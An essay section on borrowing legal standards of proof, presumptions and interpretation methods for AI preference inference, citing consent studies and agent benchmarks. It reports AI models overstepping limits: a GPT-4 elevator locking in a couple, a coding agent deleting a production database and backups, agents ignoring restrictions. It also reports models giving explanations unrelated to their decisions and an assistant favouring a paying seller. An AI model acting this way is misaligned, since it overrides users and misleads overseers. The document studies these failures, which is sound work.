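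A person who complies with a request may seem to have agreed freely. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested how well observers can tell whether compliance is voluntary. In two laboratory studies, they asked 209 people to unlock their phones and hand them over for an experimenter to look through in another room. In the first study, 100 of 103 people complied.

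Other participants only heard about the request to hand over a phone and said whether a reasonable person would agree to it. According to IFEX, a network of free-expression organizations, 86 percent in one study and 88 percent in the other predicted a refusal. People who faced the real request also reported feeling less free to refuse than the observers imagined. In the second study, telling people that they had a right to say no did not significantly reduce compliance, and about 90 percent of all the people in that study handed over their phones.

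The observers' estimates can be checked against the actual rate of compliance, and they were wrong if the observers meant them as predictions. Some observers may instead have meant that a *sensible* person would refuse. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, reduced this ambiguity by offering observers a bonus for guessing the actual rate, and the guesses were still too low. How much pressure people felt is harder to verify, because the only evidence is what they reported afterward. A laboratory also differs from a police stop, where refusing may have worse consequences.

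People who misjudge the pressure to comply will misread what others want. Suppose half of all people don't mind having their phones searched, and all of them comply. An observer who thinks only 10 percent of those who mind would comply will conclude that someone who hands over a phone has a 91 percent chance of not minding. If 94 percent of those who mind actually comply, the chance is only 52 percent, and handing over the phone is almost no evidence of not minding. The same may be true of the woman who held up her arm for the ship's surgeon, whose gesture may have been little evidence of what she wanted.

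The designer of a permission screen is in the same position as these observers. Clicking "no" looks easy to someone who isn't late for a meeting and doesn't need the software to work. Sommers and Bohns think that people comply for social reasons, not because they lack information, so telling users on the screen that they may refuse might have little effect. However, a screen exerts less social pressure than an experimenter with an outstretched hand, and these studies did not test permission screens.

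### How the same mistakes could reach AI systems

People's errors in reading intent reach AI systems most directly through human raters. Developers often collect several ratings of the same item and keep the most popular one. This removes one person's slip but not an error that most people share. Suppose raters label a story about reckless conduct as participants did in the 2011 study, with 42 percent choosing "knowing" and 40 percent "reckless". With three raters, the result is mostly luck, but with 10,000 it will almost certainly be "knowing", the wrong label. A developer who keeps the percentages will at least know that the raters disagreed.

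A language model that learns to predict human writing well should also pick up this pattern, because the writers presumably use "intentionally" much as Knobe's participants did. That is harmless if someone asks how people would describe the chairman, but a problem if a preference-learning system stores every "intentional" result as something the person wanted. A developer can avoid the word and ask whether the person expected the effect, and whether they would have acted differently without it. The chairman expected the harm and would have approved a harmless program just as readily, so he did not act in order to cause it.

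Developers also use language models to grade other models' work. If the record of a task includes the outcome, the grader may mark down a sensible decision that had an unlucky result. Developers can prevent this more easily than courts can, because a jury in a flood case will inevitably learn that there was a flood, while a developer can delete the outcome from the record before grading.

None of the human experiments described above tested whether a rater's mistake carried over into a trained model. The psychological findings make these routes plausible, but they don't show how much of each error remains after training.

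In 2024 Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with four language models, including GPT-4. The experiments covered subjects including intention, consent and the effect of bad luck on blame. The models matched people more closely in some experiments than in others. Where people showed an effect, the models tended to exaggerate it, partly because their answers varied less than people's. A grader built on such a model might therefore be both more consistent and more biased than a panel of jurors.

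Those four models are several generations old. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested a range of models on moral dilemmas and found that they favored inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could change their advice, which didn't happen with people. The researchers compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and traced these biases mainly to that training. This is evidence that a developer's methods can add a bias that human writing doesn't contain, though the dilemmas asked what someone should do and not what someone had intended.

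Repeating the human experiments with a current model would be inexpensive, but the original stories are a poor test. Philosophers and psychologists have written about Knobe's chairman for more than twenty years, so the story and the usual answers are probably in the model's training data. The model might give a careful reply about him and still judge an unfamiliar user's intent by how things turned out. A better test would use pairs of new stories that differ only in outcome and compare the model's answers about what the person wanted.

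## Can legal rules of proof be built into preference learning?

The standard of proof can be built into preference learning, because it translates into a formula for how sure an assistant should be before it acts. Presumptions translate less well, since many exist for reasons other than accuracy. Courts also rely on opposing lawyers, written reasons and appeals to catch their mistakes, and a designer would have to build substitutes for these around the learning system.

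### How sure is sure enough?

In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan argued that a verdict should depend on the costs of the two possible mistakes, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a handout for a philosophy of law course, gives his formula. Kaplan was writing about trials, but the formula also fits an assistant that has inferred a preference and must decide whether to act on it. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the preference, *F* the cost of acting if she doesn't, and *M* the cost of holding back if she does. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which is the same as

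$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for proof is 50 percent, which matches the ordinary civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 90 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives both examples and puts the "clear and convincing" standard at perhaps 75 to 80 percent. A court using that standard would be treating wrongly accepting a claim as three or four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

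Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that conventional standards of proof are a poor way to judge past acts because they ignore how people behave in anticipation of a verdict. Suppose the police ticketed parked cars at random and a court upheld half the tickets by tossing a coin. Nobody would pay for parking, so the court would fine only guilty drivers, yet the system would be useless. Kaplow wants courts to consider instead how much harm a standard deters and how much harmless activity it discourages.

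Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver, differently. He compares them to medicine, where doctors weigh surgery's benefit to the sick against its harm to the healthy, rather than recommending it for every patient who is more likely than not to be ill. His condition for the best standard in such cases can be rearranged into *F*/(*F* + *M*), so his criticism mostly does not apply to an assistant that is deciding what to do next. It does apply once users anticipate the assistant's conclusions. For example, a woman who knows that two visits to a baby-clothes website will fill her screen with strollers may stop looking for a present for her niece.

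### When the assistant can ask

Unlike a jury, which has to convict or acquit, an assistant can usually ask the user what she wants. Suppose a woman takes the train to see her mother on most Fridays, and her assistant estimates a 0.95 probability that she will want a ticket this week. A nonrefundable ticket costs £90 now and £10 more later, so in units of £10, *F* is 9 and *M* is 1. Suppose also that interrupting her with a question is as bad for her as losing £2, or 0.2 units.

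Buying the ticket has an expected loss of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, and holding back has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1, or 0.95. Asking has a loss of 0.2 if she answers correctly, so the assistant should ask if it can. If it can't, it should buy the ticket, because the probability is above the 90 percent threshold. The table shows how the best choice changes with the size of the loss from a mistake.

| Ticket | *F* | Probability needed to buy without asking | Expected loss from buying | Best choice | Best choice if she is out of reach |
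|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable for a £10 fee | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | Buy | Buy |
| Nonrefundable, £90 | 9 | 90% | 0.45 | Ask | Buy |
| Nonrefundable, £300 | 30 | 97% | 1.50 | Ask | Wait |

For the £90 ticket, asking is the best choice at any probability between 20 and about 98 percent, so the assistant's estimate doesn't need to be very accurate. If the assistant is overconfident and the true figure is 80 percent, it should still ask.

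Kaplow points out that high stakes alone don't justify a stricter standard, because multiplying the harm from both kinds of error by the same number doesn't change the threshold. Higher stakes do make it more worthwhile to ask the user. If both harms in the train example were ten times as large, the threshold would still be 90 percent, but the assistant should ask even if it were 99 percent sure.

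The calculation assumes that she reads the question. If she taps "yes" without reading half the time, the assistant still buys half of the unwanted tickets, and the expected loss from asking is 0.2 + 0.025 × 9, or 0.425, which is barely better than buying the ticket without asking. An assistant that asks too often can lead her to stop reading its questions, which makes them useless.

### Problems with a threshold

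A probability is sometimes high only because evidence is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model that Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built of the case against Sally Clark, an English mother accused of murdering her two sons. The prosecution's evidence raised the probability of guilt from about 8 percent to 70 percent. Later evidence that one of the boys had been ill reduced it to less than half a percent. An assistant should also consider how far one more fact could move its estimate. It has more reason to ask the user about a preference when its 95 percent estimate is based on two purchases than when it is based on two hundred.

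Some scholars reject numerical thresholds for trials altogether. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argued that mathematical methods conflict with other important values of a trial, even if they make it more accurate. He worried that jurors who think they are performing a calculation will forget their humanity. This is less of a concern with software, which already works by calculation. Other critics think a court should accept whichever account best explains the evidence. A designer should take that view seriously, because an assistant can only assign probabilities to explanations it has generated.

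The formula can also set the threshold for acting too low. If holding back is 99 times as bad as acting wrongly, the threshold falls to 1 percent. That may be right for calling an ambulance, but if a designer valued helpfulness highly enough, the formula would also let an assistant read a user's private messages on a slim chance that she wouldn't mind. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout raises a similar objection, that a calculation made case by case might justify convicting someone the jury knows to be innocent. Some actions need a fixed rule that no such calculation can override.

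Someone also has to choose the costs. An airline's assistant might set *F* low because a wasted ticket costs the airline nothing. The person who bears the loss should have the most say, for example by setting how much the assistant may spend without asking.

### Do assistants ask when it matters?

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that decides when to ask the user a question. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the interruption. When booking a ticket, for example, it would not ask whether the user is traveling for a birthday or a funeral if the ticket is the same either way, however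 uncertain it is about the reason.

In one test, the assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model that an earlier team had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In another test, the assistant answered ambiguous questions, and users could correct its answers. It asked fewer clarifying questions in that test, because a correction gave it much the same information as a reply to a clarifying question. This matches the refundable ticket in the table, where buying the wrong ticket costs little.

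*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on tasks including medical diagnosis and flight booking. The method did at least as well as confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task. The kitchen users were simulated, however, and real users get bored, change their minds and sometimes don't know the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that tests with real people are an important next step.

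Systems without this kind of calculation often guess. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that ten language models asked too few questions, especially late in a conversation, and that AI agents invented missing details when they could have asked for them.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents become more careful when mistakes would be worse. Five combinations of model and agent software were given 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code, each worded in 32 ways. In half of the wordings the action affected a contained system, and in the other half it affected a shared one, where a mistake would spread to other people and be impossible to undo. Under the cost-based rule, the agents should have acted less readily on the shared systems. They acted in 64.0 percent of the runs on shared systems and 65.5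 percent of the runs on contained ones.

The agents were much more sensitive to vagueness about what to change, but still not enough. When the instructions named the exact target, 68 percent of the runs in which the agents acted did what the user intended and nothing more. With the vaguest descriptions, only 9 percent did. The agents asked questions in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs. One model asked three times as often with one company's agent software as with another's, so a developer may be able to get a model to ask more questions by changing the software instead of retraining the model.

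Larger models have similar trouble. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each task had a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. The agents finished 77 percent of the tasks when the instructions were complete, but 14 percent when the goal was left out. When the restrictions were vague or missing, the agents finished about as many tasks as with complete instructions, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 percentage points.

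That last figure is partly unfair, because in half of those runs nobody had told the agents about the restrictions. But when the instructions mentioned the restrictions vaguely, the agents respected them in fewer than half of the runs. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would raise success by 24 points when the goal was missing, but only 3 points when a restriction was. An agent with no goal has an obvious reason to ask for one, but it may not notice that a restriction is missing. Neither benchmark covered the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Still, an agent can't ask about a limit it doesn't suspect, so a designer has to supply some limits by default.

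### Is a presumption a prior belief?

A rebuttable legal presumption is a default that resembles a prior belief, the probability a system starts with before it has evidence about a particular person. Both supply an answer when there is no other evidence, and enough evidence can override either. For example, if 80 percent of travelers prefer an aisle seat, an assistant can start with a 0.8 probability that its user does too, then revise it as it learns about that user.

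A presumption that shifts only the burden of production drops out once the opponent has produced enough evidence, whereas a prior belief stays in the calculation however much evidence arrives.

Many presumptions also have purposes other than accuracy. The presumption of innocence protects people from a government far more powerful than they are, and it doesn't imply that most defendants are innocent. Courts have long presumed that a married woman's husband is the father of her child, partly to give the child a secure legal status. In a discrimination case, once the applicant presents initial evidence, a presumption requires the employer to explain its decision, because the employer knows the reason and the applicant doesn't.

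A designer who wants this kind of protection should adjust how heavily each error is weighted and leave the probability estimate unchanged. Suppose 70 percent of users are happy for an assistant to tell a pharmacy about their other medicines, and the rest would be upset. The designer wants to presume that a user objects. If wrongly sharing is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping quiet, the assistant should share only when it is more than 90 percent sure that the user wouldn't mind. It therefore says nothing, even though it correctly estimates a 70 percent chance that she wouldn't mind.

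The designer could also keep the assistant silent by pretending that only 5 percent of users are happy to share, but this would distort everything the assistant learned afterward. Suppose the user mentions her medicines to the pharmacist herself, which is six times as likely if she is happy to share as if she objects. Starting from 70 percent, the probability that she is happy to share rises to 93 percent, and the assistant can share. It rises only to 24 percent if the assistant starts from 5 percent, so the assistant goes on treating her as someone who probably objects.

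### Legal interpretation for AI principles

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the methods judges use to read statutes would help AI systems apply written principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI training method, for example, a model judges answers against a list of principles. If the principles are ambiguous, different models may judge the same answer differently, making the training signal inconsistent.

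The researchers adapted 56 principles from an early version of Claude's constitution. Five open-weight models then judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. For 20 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of conversations. For two of them, including one that requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent.

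He and colleagues then took the five most disputed principles and 5,000 conversations, and told all the models to use the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods, including reading the principle narrowly by its text and reading it broadly by its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy,

$$D=-\sum_{y}P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

where *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who gave answer *y*. With two possible answers, *D* is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the judges split evenly. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions about how to interpret. Most methods helped with some principles, but others responded to only a few.

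In a second experiment, one model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different method of interpretation each time, while another model reworded the principles to reduce disagreement among the judgments. For the principle "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average entropy fell from 0.413, about what an eleven-to-one split would give, to 0.033. The other four principles in this experiment also improved a great deal.

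Part of this improvement may come from weaker requirements. One original principle required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A pasta recipe plainly doesn't promote torture, but judges could disagree about whether it opposes torture. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, though this change looks substantial. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the principle's author intended.

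These experiments also concern a different problem from preference inference. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 ran an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. GPT-4 had learned that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and when a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in. The couple's wish was clear, and the only difficulty was how to apply the rule.

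People write rules to communicate, and can rewrite them if readers disagree about what they mean. A person who lingers over a photograph of a cottage may not be trying to communicate anything. An assistant can't edit what she did to make it clearer, so it can only look for more evidence or ask her. A narrow reading of the laws of robotics might have freed the couple, but no method of reading statutes would reveal whether the woman wants to move to the country.

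### Proposals for legal alignment

In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay proposed using legal texts and reasoning to teach AI systems about human goals, especially in situations that nobody foresaw. Nicholas Caputo has since compared aligning AI to the problem of how judges should decide new cases. Both involve applying general principles to facts that the drafters never considered.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) brings this work together and distinguishes three ways to use law. Developers can make AI systems obey legal rules, as if the systems were people. They can adapt legal reasoning to help systems interpret their instructions. Or they can borrow legal structures, such as an agent's duty of loyalty. The standard of proof and the right to appeal fit best in this third category.

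Their strongest argument is about legitimacy. In a democracy, legislatures and courts make law in public and people can challenge it, whereas a few companies write most of the principles that AI systems follow. Legal rules have also survived many disputes over real facts. These are good reasons for an assistant to respect the law when its actions affect other people. They don't help much with inferring what its user likes, because no legislature has authority over whether she prefers an aisle seat. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", and an assistant that obeys every law can still misjudge what its user wants.

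### The case against borrowing from law

Most legal methods developed in disputes unusual enough to reach a judge. According to the 2012 MIT OpenCourseWare handout, about 95 percent of American criminal convictions come from plea bargains, and 97 percent of civil cases settle before a verdict. An assistant mostly makes inferences about ordinary matters like songs and groceries, where a full weighing of the evidence would waste time. Courts are also less sure of themselves when they have to predict. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, notes that several legal systems have not settled how much proof a court needs before it restricts someone for a crime they may commit later.

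A trial also depends on opposing parties, which are hard to replace in preference learning. A designer could use a second model to generate objections to the assistant's conclusion, but it might make the same mistakes. All five models that He and colleagues tested tended to interpret principles broadly, so a panel of them could agree and still be wrong. The second model also has no client, so it can raise the possibility that the woman looking at cottages is only daydreaming but can't call her to testify.

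Law also varies by country. Kolt and colleagues point out that an AI system could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user lives. For preference inference, this variation is mainly a reason not to copy a rule just because courts use it. New Zealand judges may consider negotiations that English judges would refuse to look at, even though the same email means the same thing in both countries. The rules differ because each country weighs accuracy, cost and the interests of outsiders differently. A designer has to ask whether the reason for a rule applies to the assistant.

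The most serious objection is that law has often been unjust in how it decides what a person wants. With few exceptions, English law treated a woman as having consented to sex with her husband because she had married him, whatever she said at the time. The House of Lords ended that rule only in 1991, in *R v R*. The rule was a conclusive presumption about the wife's wishes, and it benefited her husband. A system that learned what people want from old cases could absorb assumptions like this one, and it might apply them far more often than any court did.

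This argues strongly against using law as a source of facts about people, but less strongly against borrowing its procedures, because appeals, published reasons and public criticism also helped expose such rules, although very slowly.

### Safeguards an AI system could copy

Recording reasons is probably the easiest safeguard to copy, provided they are the real reasons. Kolt and colleagues note that officials who must justify their decisions are easier to oversee, but current methods for explaining an AI system's output are often unreliable. A model may produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with its decision. A designer can check for this by removing the evidence the explanation cites and having the system decide again. If an assistant says it bought the ticket because of the user's Friday visits, but still buys it after those visits are removed from its records, the explanation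 is wrong.

A right to correct an inference would take the place of an appeal. European data protection law already lets people correct inaccurate personal data, though a guess about someone's taste is harder to prove wrong than an address. An assistant that works for the user shouldn't require proof. If she says she doesn't want to move to the country, it should accept this and revise whatever it concluded from the mistaken inference. Otherwise it may stop showing her cottages but keep recommending rural schools.

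The right to correct the assistant's inferences is of little use if the user never learns what they are, so the assistant should show her the ones it relies on most. Corrections also come too late for some actions. Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production database and its backups. They recommend that the operating system block destructive commands or require confirmation for them, whatever the model has concluded. This is sensible because it works even when the model badly misjudges what the user wants.

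An appeal court's independence is much harder to copy. The court doesn't work for the trial judge, but a user who complains about an assistant usually complains to the company that built it. She can correct a mistake about train tickets herself, but if the assistant keeps choosing the seller that pays the company, she may never notice, and the company has little reason to tell her. An outside auditor with access to the reasons recorded for many users could find that pattern, although those records would also reveal a great deal about the users' private lives.
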